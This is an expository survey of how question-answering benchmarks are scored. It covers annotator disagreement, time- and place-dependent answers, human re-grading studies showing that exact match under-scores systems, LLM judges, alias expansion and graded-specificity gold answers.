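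Open questions such as "Name three cities in Europe" have many good answers without being ambiguous. *Diversity is Not Ambiguity* (2026) separates open questions from ambiguous ones and excludes the open ones when it scores response quality. It also excludes questions like "Who won?", where the missing context is obvious and the only useful reply is to ask for it.

### Answers that depend on the date or the place

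The answer to a question may also depend on when or where someone asks it. In *SituatedQA* (Zhang and Choi, 2021), annotators judged this to be true of about 16.5% of NQ-Open questions. Of the 150 rejected answers that Roberts and colleagues read, 17 were to questions that nobody could answer without knowing the date or the source document.

Annotators disagree about which questions belong to this group. Fleiss's kappa was 0.62 for whether an answer depends on time and 0.56 for whether it depends on place. Annotators split on "when were electric trains introduced", for example, since the question could refer to the world or to the asker's own country. They may also wrongly think an answer is fixed because they do not know a relevant fact, such as that Kazakhstan has moved its capital.

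Checking for agreement between annotators tends to remove questions whose answers depend on place but keep those whose answers depend on date. Annotators all work at about the same time, so they give the same current answer to a question that depends on date. They tend to reject questions that depend on place because they cannot agree on which place the asker means. These were so scarce that Zhang and Choi had to make their own by deleting place names from NQ-Open questions. "When was the last time states were created?" has the answer 1959 in the United States and 1996 in Nigeria.

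Some gold answers have gone out of date since the benchmarks were built. Jiang, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *When Benchmarks Age*, identified the time-sensitive questions in five benchmarks and searched the web for the current answers. By July 2025, the gold answer was outdated for 24.19% of the time-sensitive questions in Natural Questions, 37.05% of those in TriviaQA and 63.78% of those in BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions. If roughly one NQ-Open question in six depends on the date, about 4% of that whole benchmark would be out of date.

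The automatic search was right only about 90% of the time when people checked it, so part of the measured ageing comes from search errors. Jiang and colleagues also report how often a model gives the current answer but is marked wrong because the gold answer is old. On the time-sensitive questions in Natural Questions, this happened 24.06% of the time for GPT-4o-mini and between 9.5% and 16% of the time for the other seven models. The GPT-4o-mini figure is hard to believe, because it would mean the model gave the new answer to almost every question whose gold answer had expired. GPT-4o-mini also extracted the "current" answers from the search results, so it may have been credited for repeating its own mistakes.

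### Sources that contradict each other

Sometimes the sources themselves disagree. Nachshoni, Cattan and colleagues (2025) built NatConfQA, a benchmark of such cases, in *Consensus or Conflict?*. Real contradictions are rare in randomly chosen texts, so they started from two fact-checking datasets, one about climate and one about health, and took claims that some passages support and others refute. Two annotators confirmed each contradiction, wrote a question that would bring it out, listed the answers found in the passages and marked which pairs conflict. For a question about the change in temperature that greenhouse gases cause, one source gives 0.45°C and another 0.8°C, which cannot both be true. Dogs, cats and ferrets are compatible answers to a question about which pets can test positive for the virus that causes COVID-19.

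The benchmark has 269 questions with conflicting answers and 408 without. For 40 of them, a third person checked whether the passages supported the answers and contradicted each other, and confirmed 93% of the answers and 92% of the conflicts. Nobody judged which of the conflicting passages was right.

Eight language models answered the questions using the passages provided. When told only to answer, they pointed out between 38% and 68% of the conflicts. Telling them to look for conflicts raised every model's result, by between 7.5 and 27.6 points. A language model scored the responses, though human marks for two of the models showed the same trend. Nachshoni and colleagues also read 160 responses to the plain instruction and found faults in 80. In 42% of the faulty responses the model simply picked one answer, and in 13% it made up information to reconcile the sources.

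A benchmark with a single gold answer would reward models for picking one answer when sources disagree. If the annotator had read the page that said 0.8°C, a model that answered "0.8°C" would get full marks, while one that reported both figures and explained the disagreement would fail exact match.

### Noise or legitimate variation

Researchers differ on how to handle disagreement over gold answers. Many treat it as noise that benchmark makers should remove by ruling on disputed answers or dropping the question. Others think much of it shows a range of acceptable answers and that a benchmark should keep it.

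The case for removing disagreement between annotators is strong when the question is factual, because a grader has to mark each response and somebody must decide which answers are correct. If annotators understand a question differently, an editor can usually rewrite it so that they agree on its meaning. The AmbigQA workers did this with a question about a Harry Potter film. Once the question asks when the film reached cinemas, only one date is correct.

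Pooling answers also removes many careless mistakes. If five people each have an 80% chance of being right and make their mistakes independently, the majority is right 94% of the time. *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2026) found that relying on one person is risky in a different task, deciding whether a picture supports a sentence. When five new annotators voted on items that originally had one label each, the majority vote agreed with 82.67% of the original "contradiction" labels but only about 70% of the other two kinds. SimpleQA used a stricter rule than a majority vote, keeping only questions on which two people independently gave the same answer.

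Removing every question with more than one answer would cut NQ-Open by about half, and the remaining questions would be less like what people type into a search engine.

Majorities can also be wrong. Palomaki, Rhinehart and Tseng showed this in *A Case for a Range of Acceptable Annotations* (2018), using labels that crowdworkers had given to sound clips. Six of ten people called a recording of an electric kitchen beater a drill, which is false, and two called it a machine, which is vague but true. In a medical dataset, 13 of 15 people said that fungi "cause" fungal infections and one chose "associated with", which is also acceptable because anything that causes an infection is associated with it. Palomaki and colleagues define acceptable variation as the range of answers that meet the task's standard of quality, however many people gave each one. They allow that some items have only one right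 answer.

Palomaki also worked on Natural Questions, whose expert study applies much the same idea to answers through its "correct but debatable" class. The weakness is that someone must still decide where the acceptable range ends, which is itself a form of adjudication.

Xu, Santosh and Plank (2025) make a more ambitious version of this argument in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*. They reserve the word "error" for labels that people gave for bad reasons, such as misreading the instructions or clicking the wrong button. The remaining differences between labels are human label variation, which comes from real ambiguity or differences in outlook. They want datasets to preserve this variation as an end in itself (the "Selbstzweck" of the title). They cite evidence that annotators disagree on over 30% of the examples in two datasets of preferences between AI responses, and that error explains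 fewer than a quarter of those cases. Their argument is most convincing when people are judging which response is more helpful or whether a comment is hateful, and less so when the question is what year a film came out. Xu and colleagues also admit that telling error from variation is difficult in practice.

For factual questions, a sensible policy depends on why people disagree. If they read the question differently, each reading needs its own answer and its own wording of the question. If they choose different spans, the grader needs to accept more variation. If the answer changes over time, it needs a date, and if sources conflict, the gold answer needs to report the conflict. These cases can't be distinguished from an agreement figure alone, because kappa falls in much the same way when an annotator is careless as when a question has two good answers.

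High agreement can mislead as well. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, write an annotator's label as a sum, in the version of their model where each item has one true label:

label = true label + difficulty of the item + habits of the annotator + passing lapses

Averaging over more annotators tends to cancel out individual habits and lapses, but not the effect of an item's difficulty, which all of them share. The earlier calculation that gave 94% treated this shared effect as zero.

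Errors that annotators share often come from what they read. NQ-Open gives John Fitch as the gold answer for the first person inducted into the National Inventors Hall of Fame. Fitch entered in 2006, 33 years after Thomas Edison, but a Wikipedia list mentions him as the earliest-born member. Five hurried annotators looking at that list could have agreed perfectly on "John Fitch."

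## People re-grading the answers that matching rejected

Disagreement between annotators shows that a gold set could have turned out differently, but not how many points a system loses as a result. To measure that, researchers ask people to grade the answers of real systems, then compare those grades with the exact-match results. The two most detailed studies of this kind date from 2021 and 2023. The systems they tested are long out of date, but many researchers still use exact match.

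### The EfficientQA competition

*NeurIPS 2020 EfficientQA Competition* (Min, Boyd-Graber and colleagues, 2021) describes a 2020 contest for question-answering systems with limited disk space. The questions were Google queries, collected in the same way as Natural Questions but slightly later, with up to five gold answers each. There were four tracks: one with no size limit, one for systems under 6 GiB, one for systems under 500 MiB, and one for the smallest system to reach 25% accuracy. The organisers used exact match to identify the leading systems, then sent the responses of eight of them to human raters.

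Three raters judged each response. A rater worked out what the question meant, searching the web if necessary, decided whether it was ambiguous, and chose one of three labels:

- **Definitely correct:** correct on a usual interpretation of the question.
- **Possibly correct:** could be correct on some interpretation.
- **Definitely incorrect.**

If a question's answer had changed over time, raters had to assume the question could have been asked at any time since the web began, and to choose "possibly correct" for a response that may have been right at some point. A response passed the strict standard if at least two raters chose "definitely correct", and the lenient standard if at least two chose "definitely correct" or "possibly correct".

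| Track | System | Exact match | Strict standard | Lenient standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | MS UnitedQA | 54.0% | 65.8% | 78.1% |
| No limit | FB Hybrid | 53.9% | 67.4% | 79.9% |
| 6 GiB | FB system | 53.3% | 65.2% | 76.1% |
| 6 GiB | Soseki | 50.2% | 62.0% | 73.8% |
| 6 GiB | R2-D2 | 47.3% | 59.0% | 70.3% |
| 500 MiB | UCLNLP-FB | 33.4% | 39.4% | 47.4% |
| 500 MiB | NAVER RDR | 32.1% | 42.2% | 55.0% |
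| Smallest | UCLNLP-FB (29M) | 26.8% | 32.5% | 41.2% |

Under the strict standard, every system's score rose 18% to 32% above its exact-match score, or 6 to 13 percentage points. Under the lenient standard, the relative gains were 42% to 71%.

Because the gains were uneven, two pairs of systems changed places. In the 500 MiB track, UCLNLP-FB beat NAVER RDR by 1.4 points on exact match but lost to it by 2.8 points when people graded the answers. In the track with no limit, MS UnitedQA led by 0.1 points on exact match but trailed by 1.6 under human grading. Min, Boyd-Graber and colleagues don't explain why NAVER RDR gained so much more than UCLNLP-FB. One possible reason is that UCLNLP-FB finds the most similar question in a stored list and returns its answer. Some of that list comes from Natural Questions, so the answers may already have been in the form that exact match accepts.

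### How far the raters agreed

| Decision | Pairwise agreement | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Which of the three labels | 69.2% | 0.538 |
| Definitely correct or not | 85.7% | 0.714 |
| At least possibly correct or not | 76.7% | 0.534 |
| Is the question ambiguous? | 61.3% | 0.226 |

The raters mostly agreed on which responses were plainly right, but they agreed little more than chance on whether a question was ambiguous. This fits the finding in *AmbigQA* that ambiguity is hard to see from the question alone.

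All three raters, for example, called the question "who has the most superbowl rings" ambiguous, since it could be about a player, a team or anyone at all, including coaches. "Pittsburgh Steelers", the right answer if the question is about teams, got one vote for each label. "Tom Brady" got two votes for "definitely correct" and none for "incorrect", although two coaches have more rings than he does. Min, Boyd-Graber and colleagues concluded that raters were applying their own idea of what the questioner wanted. They recommended the strict standard as the main score because the lenient one accepted too many answers.

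They then looked at why people had accepted responses that matched no gold answer. They took 50 questions with such a response labeled "definitely correct" and 50 with one labeled "possibly correct". The columns add up to more than 100% because one question can have several responses.

| Reason for the mismatch | Definitely correct | Possibly correct | Example question | Gold answer | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
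| Same meaning | 60% | 22% | What movie is *Bring It On: The Musical* based on? | Bring It On | 2000 film of the same name |
| Ambiguous person, thing or event | 20% | 20% | Gold woman in *Guardians of the Galaxy 2* | Ayesha (the character) | Elizabeth Debicki (the actress) |
| Different granularity | 14% | 6% | Where did the industrial revolution in the United States begin? | in Pawtucket | Rhode Island |
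| Open-ended question | 6% | 4% | City in the Midwest of the United States | Des Moines | Kansas City |
| Wrong gold answer | 2% | 6% | When did Universal Studios become a theme park? | 1965 | July 15, 1964 |
| Unclear type of answer | 0% | 20% | When did Naruto find out about Jiraiya's death? | Somber News (an episode) | February 23, 2013 |
| Depends on the date | 0% | 18% | Who goes to the Big 12 championship game? | Oklahoma Sooners | TCU Horned Frogs |
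| Not what the questioner meant | 0% | 8% | While the United States dealt with the depression it was also facing | Racial tensions | great depression, economic downturns |
| Error in Wikipedia | 0% | 4% | What is the largest US military base by population? | Fort Bragg | Fort Hood |
| True only in some places | 0% | 4% | Who appointed the chief justice of the high court? | President | president of India |
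| Wrong response | 0% | 2% | When did banded iron formations form? | Precambrian | some 185 billion years ago |

Each question is worth 2% here, so these shares are rough. The 60% for "same meaning" could plausibly be anywhere from about 46% to 74%. Still, most of the responses that people accepted without hesitation differed from the gold answer only in wording, while most of the doubtful ones came from unclear questions. The lenient standard was loose enough that, in the last row, at least two raters must have accepted an age more than ten times that of the universe.

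To see whether ambiguity was distorting the results, Min, Boyd-Graber and colleagues rescored the systems on the 51.5% of questions that no rater had called ambiguous and for which at least three of the five original annotators had found a short answer. The two standards gave similar scores on these questions, with MS UnitedQA getting 78.2% on the strict one and 81.2% on the lenient one. By subtraction, it must have scored about 53% and 75% on the remaining questions, which therefore account for almost all of the gap between the standards.

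They report that the overall rankings were the same on this subset. This holds within each track, but across tracks MS UnitedQA led the 6 GiB FB system by 0.6 points on all questions and trailed it by 0.9 on the unambiguous ones. Ambiguous questions therefore did little to change the order of the systems. The change in order in the 500 MiB track came from replacing exact match with human grading, and it holds on both sets of questions.

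The organisers applied another standard in a live match between the best systems and a team of trivia experts. They left out the most ambiguous questions, and a judge researched every answer. "To pass away" was an acceptable answer to a question about what it means to cross the rainbow bridge, although the only gold answer was "heaven".

### Twelve systems on 301 questions

The raters in 2020 marked short answers, but by the time Kamalloo and colleagues repeated the exercise, language models were replying in sentences. They drew 301 questions at random from the NQ-Open test set and collected answers from 12 systems. Ten searched Wikipedia and then copied or wrote an answer from what they found. The other two were versions of the same language model, OpenAI's InstructGPT, answering without searching. One was given only the question, and the other was first given 64 example questions and answers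 from the NQ-Open training data.

Together, the 12 systems produced 1,490 distinct answers. Two annotators judged each one and could use a search engine. They saw only the question and the answer, not which system the answer came from or whether it was a gold answer. A third annotator settled the 13.6% of cases where they disagreed. Kamalloo and colleagues then added every accepted answer to the gold set and recomputed the scores.

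They also tried three automatic graders on the same answers: BEM, the trained metric from Bulian and colleagues, and two LLM judges, InstructGPT and GPT-4. The LLM judges received the question, the gold answer and the candidate, and were then asked "Is candidate correct?" The table shows six of the systems.

| System | Exact match | Token F1 | BEM | InstructGPT as judge | GPT-4 as judge | People |
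|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT, no examples | 12.6 | 27.5 | 63.5 | 77.1 | 68.8 | 71.4 |
| InstructGPT, 64 examples | 33.9 | 50.5 | 59.5 | 67.8 | 68.8 | 75.8 |
| DPR | 45.9 | 52.3 | 52.5 | 55.1 | 56.5 | 58.8 |
| FiD-KD | 50.8 | 61.2 | 65.8 | 70.4 | 69.4 | 73.1 |
| R2-D2 | 52.8 | 61.4 | 63.8 | 68.4 | 65.8 | 71.4 |
| EMDR² | 53.2 | 62.6 | 64.5 | 68.4 | 68.4 | 73.1 |

InstructGPT without examples scored 12.6% on exact match, by far the worst of the 12 systems, but 71.4% on human marking, where it tied with R2-D2, one of the best. InstructGPT with examples is the same model with a different prompt. The two versions are 21 points apart on exact match but only 4 points apart on human marking, so the examples mostly taught the model to write answers in a form that counts as correct under exact match.

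The effect on the ranking was large. Kamalloo and colleagues measured it with Kendall's tau, which compares two rankings one pair of systems at a time:

tau = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

Exact match and the annotators ranked 39 of the 66 pairs among the twelve systems in the same order and 24 in the opposite order, with three ties. Subtracting 24 from 39 and dividing by 66 gives a rank correlation of 0.23, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. The correlation with the annotators' ranking was 0.37 for token F1, 0.70 for BEM, 0.75 for InstructGPT as judge and 0.79 for GPT-4 as judge.

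However, 17 of the 24 reversed pairs involve InstructGPT. Among the ten search-based systems, the published scores give a tau of about 0.65. Exact match ranked systems tolerably well when they all answered in a few words, but failed when some wrote in a different style.

### Why exact match rejected correct answers

The annotators accepted 493 answers that matched no gold answer, about a third of all the distinct answers. Kamalloo and colleagues sorted them by cause.

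| Cause | Share | Example question | Gold answer | Accepted response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic equivalence | 50.3% | (names of the same man) | Bhimrao Ramji Ambedkar | B. R. Ambedkar |
| List questions | 20.6% | What is an example of a government monopoly in the United States? | (others) | the United States Postal Service |
| Granularity | 15.0% | Where is the Citrus Bowl held this year? | Camping World Stadium | Orlando, Florida |
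| Data quality (ambiguous question or wrong gold answer) | about 14% | What is the largest ethnic group in Mexico today? | K'iche' | Mestizos |

The sources of the Ambedkar and Citrus Bowl pairs do not record which wording was the gold answer, so the order in those rows is arbitrary. The most common type of semantic equivalence was an answer with a few words more or fewer, such as "citizens" and "ordinary citizens" (11.4% of the total). Correct answers inside a longer sentence made up 10.1%, and different names for the same person or thing made up 9.3%. The list group also includes questions that ask for two things. The gold answer to "when was the canadian pacific railway started and finished?" was "between 1881 and 1885", so matching rejected "Started in 1881 and finished in 1885".

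These shares resemble those from EfficientQA, where different wording of the same answer was also the largest cause. But they are shares of distinct answers, not of questions. A question with dozens of right answers can contribute a different answer from each system, while a question with one right answer contributes at most a few wordings of it, so the share for list questions would probably be lower if each question counted once.

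The automatic graders accepted most of these 493 answers. GPT-4 still rejected 137, InstructGPT 149 and BEM 217. They handled different wordings and granularity well but did much less well on list questions. The two LLM judges rejected about half of the list answers (more than 10% of the 493), and BEM rejected two thirds (14% of the 493). On ambiguous questions and wrong gold answers, the graders did hardly better than exact match, as one would expect, since the right answer in those cases differs in meaning from the gold answer.

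Some grading errors were odder. BEM rejected "P-A-D-A-W-A-N." when the gold answer was "Padawan". InstructGPT rejected two answers that appeared in the middle of a list of gold answers, but accepted them once the annotators' team moved them to the top. GPT-4 rejected "Jermaine Jackson" as the singer on a Michael Jackson collaboration, although this was a gold answer. Twice it judged the answer both incorrect and correct in the same sentence.

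### Invented details that graders accepted

Exact match almost never accepts a wrong answer, because a wrong answer has to be identical to a gold one to pass. Graders that read for meaning can be too generous, and Kamalloo and colleagues found a case of it. The annotators had judged 86 answers from InstructGPT without examples to be wrong. In 47 of these they found "unattributable" content, meaning claims that no source supports. The answers were long and fluent, and the graders accepted many of them:

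| Grader | Accepted of the 47 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | 30 | 64% |
| BEM | 18 | 38% |
| GPT-4 | 9 | 19% |

InstructGPT was therefore grading answers it had made up, and it accepted nearly two thirds of them. It also ranked InstructGPT without examples first, at 77.1%, nearly 6 points above the human figure. BEM, which is not the same kind of language model, made the same mistake to a lesser degree. Both rated InstructGPT without examples above InstructGPT with examples, while the annotators ranked them the other way round.

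All 47 answers come from one 2022 model, so the percentages are weak evidence about judges or models in use now. The verdicts are also somewhat uncertain. Kamalloo and colleagues use one of these answers as their opening example. Asked who won the Oscar for best actor in 1975, InstructGPT replied with a detailed sentence about Jack Nicholson, which they mark as wrong because he won in 1976. But the award was for a film released in 1975, and lists of Oscar winners often go by the year of the film, so a more lenient annotator could have accepted the answer.

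### Gold answers written as patterns

An old alternative to a list of gold answers is a regular expression, a pattern that can match many texts. In "Tim(othy)?( Donald)? Cook", each question mark makes the bracketed letters before it optional, so the pattern matches "Tim Cook", "Timothy Cook" and "Timothy Donald Cook". A program can also search for the pattern anywhere in a response, so an answer written as a full sentence can still match.

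The TREC evaluations of the early 2000s produced gold answers of this kind, and Kamalloo and colleagues repeated their experiment on them. They used CuratedTREC 2002, which has 444 questions after an earlier team removed the ambiguous and outdated ones. Seven of the 12 systems could run on it without further training. The search-based systems searched the original TREC collection, about a million English news articles from the late 1990s, and InstructGPT again answered from memory. Two annotators judged 1,872 distinct answers and disagreed on only 8.0% of them, with a kappa of 0.835.

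Here, human marking raised the scores by 9.9 points on average, compared with 24 points on NQ-Open. The systems ranked in the same order under the patterns, BEM, the LLM judge and the annotators, except that the two versions of InstructGPT swapped places. Patterns seem to avoid much of the under-scoring, but the cleaner questions and different set of systems probably also explain part of the smaller gap. Someone also has to write each pattern and anticipate the possible answers.

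The comparison between InstructGPT and LCCmain2002, the best system of the 2002 evaluation, did depend on the marking method. LCCmain2002, a heavily engineered program, had scored 88.1%. Under the patterns, it beat every modern system, including the search-based ones by about 20 points. Under human marking, InstructGPT beat it by 1.9 points without examples and 2.9 with them. The patterns may favour LCCmain2002 somewhat, because they were developed from evaluations that included it but not InstructGPT, whose wordings they were not written to cover.

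### What the design can show

Both studies asked people whether a response was correct, not just whether it was equivalent to a gold answer. They are therefore better evidence about correctness than a comparison of texts, but their results depend on how the researchers set up the marking.

The re-grading by Kamalloo and colleagues could raise a system's score but not lower it, because they added accepted answers to the gold set and removed none. A system that gave "K'iche'" as the largest ethnic group in Mexico would still be marked correct, although the annotators knew the answer was wrong. The re-graded figure therefore overstates the accuracy of a system that repeats such errors. In EfficientQA, human judgments replaced exact match for whole responses, so in principle they could also lower a score.

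The annotators were also the paper's authors. Hiding the source of each answer was a sensible precaution, but it can't have worked fully. InstructGPT wrote long sentences when prompted without examples, while the search-based systems wrote a few words, so anyone who knew the experiment could guess which answers came from the language model. Nothing suggests that this swayed the annotators, but independent raters would have removed the doubt.

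With only 301 questions, a score near 70% has a margin of error of about 5 points either way. InstructGPT with examples led the two next-best systems by 2.7 points, or eight questions, which is too few to establish Kamalloo and colleagues' claim that it was the best system. The rise from 12.6% to 71.4% is far too large for chance to explain.

Web search helps raters check facts they don't know, but it also exposes them to errors on the web. In EfficientQA, at least two raters accepted Fort Hood as possibly the largest military base because Wikipedia described it that way. The team of trivia experts gave the same wrong answer.

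The standard of correctness matters more than any of these. A system called R2-D2 took part in both studies, in different versions and on different questions. In EfficientQA, human grading raised its score by 25% under the strict standard and by 49% under the lenient one. In the 2023 study the increase was 35%, which suggests that the annotators' standard fell between those two. They counted a list question as answered if the response gave one right member, and they accepted either of two dates for the next episode of the series *iZombie*, since the answer depended on when the question was asked. UCLNLP-FB got similar credit in 2020 for a question about the new season of *Saturday Night Live*. It gave the date for 2017 because it had looked up a question about that year. The gold answer was the date for 2018, but the organisers counted the response among the correct ones that exact match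 had missed, though it would have been useless to someone asking in 2018.

### Newer models

Later studies have repeated this re-grading with newer language models, usually while testing LLM judges. Badshah and Sajjad (2025), in *DAFE*, asked three graduate students to grade five models' answers to 300 questions from each of several benchmarks. Their baseline counted a response as correct if a gold answer appeared anywhere in it, so a response could not fail for its length alone, as it can under ordinary exact match.

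| Model | NQ-Open, gold answer contained | NQ-Open, people | TriviaQA, gold answer contained | TriviaQA, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 35.0% | 60.3% | 77.3% | 94.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 31.7% | 66.3% | 74.3% | 94.7% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 36.3% | 65.3% | 74.3% | 93.0% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 23.7% | 56.7% | 64.7% | 90.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 22.7% | 46.0% | 62.0% | 83.7% |

Even this looser form of matching still missed 23 to 35 points of accuracy on NQ-Open and 17 to 26 on TriviaQA, which stores more alternative names. It also changed the ranking of the models again, with Llama 3.1 70B third on NQ-Open by matching but first by human marking. Matching wrongly accepted only 11 answers in 7,500 verdicts. In one, the response gave 1944 as the year a war started, but the gold answer was 1944 as the year it ended.

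These raters saw the gold answer and were told to base their verdicts mainly on it. Their marks are therefore closer to answer equivalence than to correctness, and they may have marked some correct answers wrong for differing from the gold answer. Seeing the gold answer probably also explains why they agreed so often, on more than 96% of answers in most cases. For DeepSeek-V3 on TriviaQA, they agreed on 90.0% of answers and the kappa was only 0.456, almost exactly what one would expect from a sample with few wrong answers. A few of their results are hard to believe. For example, on FreshQA, which includes questions about recent events, they gave Mistral 7B 81.7% and the much larger Llama 3.1 70B 77.7%.

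Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues (2024), in *Judging the Judges*, reached a more favourable verdict on matching. People marked the answers of nine models to 400 TriviaQA questions. Marks based on whether a response contained a gold answer agreed only moderately with the human marks, with a chance-corrected agreement of 0.64, compared with 0.96 between individual people and the majority. Yet matching ranked the nine models in almost the same order as people did, with a rank correlation of 0.99, probably because it was too strict with all of them to a similar degree. The models differed widely in ability, from Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters to GPT-4 Turbo. Unlike InstructGPT without examples, all of them had seen five sample answers showing the expected style.

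*Reassessing Extractive QA Datasets at Scale* (Ho, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports a much lower figure. Two of its authors marked 1,288 answers by eight models to questions that came with a passage. The average correlation with their marks was 0.22 for exact match and 0.40 for token F1. But these answers can't be a typical sample, because Llama 3.1 70B matched the gold answer on 61% of the questions in one of the four benchmarks and on none of the questions in the sample. Whatever the cause, the correlation is weak evidence of how exact match performs on a whole benchmark. The study also had to discard 39 of the 200 questions it drew because the gold answer was wrong.

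For one type of fact in *Inside-Out* (2025), exact match accepted 669 candidate answers, and an LLM judge accepted another 2,887 that exact match had rejected. A hand check of 135 of the judge's additions found 129 correct. At that rate, exact match found only about a fifth of the correct answers that the two methods found together. *Evaluation of retrieval-based QA on QUEST-LOFT* (2025) re-checked the gold answers as well as the models' answers. For each question, which can have many answers, it pooled both sets and looked for evidence for every item in the documents and on the web. Some answers that it had counted as model errors seemed to be right and missing from the gold set, while some gold answers were debatable or not fully backed by the evidence. Re-checking both sets can therefore lower scores as well as raise them.

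Badshah and Sajjad's raters marked answers from five models, the newest of which, DeepSeek-V3, came out in December 2024. Today's models make fewer real mistakes, so false rejections make up a larger share of the answers that matching rejects. On TriviaQA, matching rejected 38% of Mistral 7B's answers, and people accepted 57% of those. It rejected 26% of Llama 3.1 70B's answers, and people accepted 79% of those.

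## Adding more accepted answers to the gold set

People have to re-grade answers for every new system. It takes less work to keep exact match and add accepted answers to the gold set, so that a response can match any of several names for the same thing. The longer list takes no extra work to use, anyone can inspect it, and a response gets the same mark on every run.

### Aliases from a knowledge base

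Si and colleagues took extra answers from Freebase, a database that lists alternative names for people, places and other things. If a gold answer had a Freebase entry, they added all its aliases to the gold set. For "Sun Life Stadium", they added "Joe Robbie Stadium", "Dolphins Stadium", "Land Shark Stadium" and two more. For TriviaQA, they used the Wikipedia aliases that the benchmark's makers had already released, and compared the results with scoring against the main answer alone. They then scored a system that searched Wikipedia and copied a span from the text it found.

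| Benchmark | Gold answers with aliases in Freebase | Answers per question, before and after | Exact match, original list | Exact match, longer list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 88% | 1.00 → 14.03 | 49.9% | 54.7% |
| Natural Questions | 72% | 1.74 → 13.04 | 34.9% | 36.4% |
| SQuAD (without its passages) | 32% | 1.00 → 5.60 | 18.9% | 19.6% |

TriviaQA gained most because nearly all its answers are names of things with Wikipedia articles. Natural Questions has fewer such answers, and its annotators had already supplied some variants. In SQuAD, two thirds of the gold answers had no aliases to add. The gain also depended on the database. In a separate run on TriviaQA, aliases from Wikipedia added 4.8 points and those from Freebase added 2.4.

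The 1.5-point gain on Natural Questions is a small part of what exact match misses. Human raters in the EfficientQA competition added at least 6 points, and different names for the same thing caused only 9.3% of the false rejections that Kamalloo and colleagues categorized.

A database of names cannot supply most of the rest. Freebase has no list of other ways to write "between 1881 and 1885" or "ordinary citizens". A short program could produce "April 15th" from "April 15", but for numbers, benchmark makers must also decide how far off a response may be, and some store an acceptable range. Phrases are harder, since nobody can list every rewording. Si and colleagues left answers that are not names to future work. Aliases also don't help when a system replies in a full sentence, unless the grader searches for the gold answer inside the response.

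### Aliases that admit wrong answers

A list that accepted every answer would give every system 100%, so a higher score alone doesn't show that the longer list is better. Si and colleagues therefore read 50 responses per benchmark that were marked wrong before the aliases were added and right afterwards. All 50 were correct on TriviaQA, 48 on Natural Questions and 47 on SQuAD. One debatable response named "Rufus" as the singer of "Tell Me Something Good". The gold answer was "Rufus and Chaka Khan", and Chaka Khan was the band's vocalist. If 4% of all the new matches on Natural Questions are doubtful, as in the sample, they inflate the score by only 0.06 points.

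The same aliases caused more problems in training. The part of the system that picks out the answer learns from passages that contain a gold answer, so adding aliases gives it more training passages. When Si and colleagues retrained it with the aliases and scored it against the original lists, exact match rose by 0.9 points on Natural Questions and 0.1 on TriviaQA, but fell by 0.6 on SQuAD. They read 50 of the added passages for each benchmark and judged one wrong for Natural Questions, six for TriviaQA and 16 for SQuAD.

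The errors were more common here because a passage counted if it contained the alias, whether or not it answered the question. For a question with the answer "3", the alias "III" picked out a passage about a plant classification called "APG III". Other aliases were wrong answers to the question. One SQuAD question asks for the nickname of Everton football club, and the database listed "Everton F. C." as an alias for the gold answer, "the people's club". In a test set, that alias would give full marks to a system that just repeated the club's name.

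Whether two names for the same thing are both correct answers depends on the question, but the database lists aliases without reference to any question. For example, if a question asks what the Miami stadium was called in 1990, the correct answer is Joe Robbie Stadium. Adding the aliases to the gold set would also make "Land Shark Stadium", its name in 2009, an accepted answer.

### Making the system use the listed name

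Instead of adding accepted answers, researchers can restrict what the system may write. *Retrieval-Constrained Decoding Reveals Underestimated Parametric Knowledge in Language Models* (El Hamdani, Haffoudhi et al., 2025) gave each possible answer one official name, usually a Wikipedia title, and allowed the model to output only those names. On 19,137 questions made from a knowledge base, this raised the F1 of Llama 3.1 70B from 32.3% to 46.0%. Llama 3.1 8B reached 33.0% with the restriction, slightly more than the 70B model without it.

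Not all of that gain comes from wording. For each question, the model could choose only from the values that the knowledge base holds for that type of fact, such as every award for a question about awards. This gave the model a hint by ruling out answers of the wrong kind. The restriction can also make an answer more specific. Asked what the Washington Square Arch is made of, the unrestricted model answered "marble", and the restricted one gave the gold answer, "Tuckahoe marble". The method also requires control over how the model picks each word, which companies that sell access to their models do not usually offer.

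### Gold answers at several levels of detail

"Marble" is a true answer with less detail, which an alias list can't represent, because every entry on it earns the same mark. Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Narrowing the Knowledge Evaluation Gap*, proposed an ordered list that runs from the most specific answer to the vaguest acceptable one. They call the scheme GRANOLA, and built a test set of 12,452 questions as follows:

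1. Take a question and its gold answer from EntityQuestions, a benchmark made by turning database facts into questions.
2. Look up the thing the question is about and the answer in Wikidata, a public database linked to Wikipedia, and copy its short description of each.
3. Give a language model, PaLM 2-L, the question, the answer and the descriptions, and ask for a numbered list of coarser answers that stops before they become trivial.
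4. Remove questions where the description seems to belong to something else of the same name, along with trivial answers such as "person".

For "Where was Fiona Lewis born?" the list is Westcliff-on-Sea, Essex, England. A response is accurate if its token F1 against any entry passes a threshold. A second score, informativeness, depends on the level of the first entry it matches:

informativeness = e^(−λ × (level − 1))

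The evaluator chooses λ, which sets how fast credit falls. With λ = 0.5, Westcliff-on-Sea earns 1, Essex 0.61 and England 0.37. A wrong answer earns 0.

Yona and colleagues checked 124 questions with 358 answers by hand. Every answer was factually correct, but 6% were trivial and 9% were out of order. The number of levels is also somewhat arbitrary, because the model decided how many to write. *Granuscore* (Ellinger, Fichtl and colleagues, 2026) found that "England" appears 487 times in the data, at varying levels. If the model had skipped Essex in the list above, "England" would have scored 0.61 instead of 0.37.

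The threshold is another weakness. Yona and colleagues show "London", as an answer to a question about where someone died, matching "London Borough of Sutton" with a token F1 of 0.40. The match is fair because Sutton is in London, but "London Borough of Croydon", a different place, would score 0.75 against the same entry.

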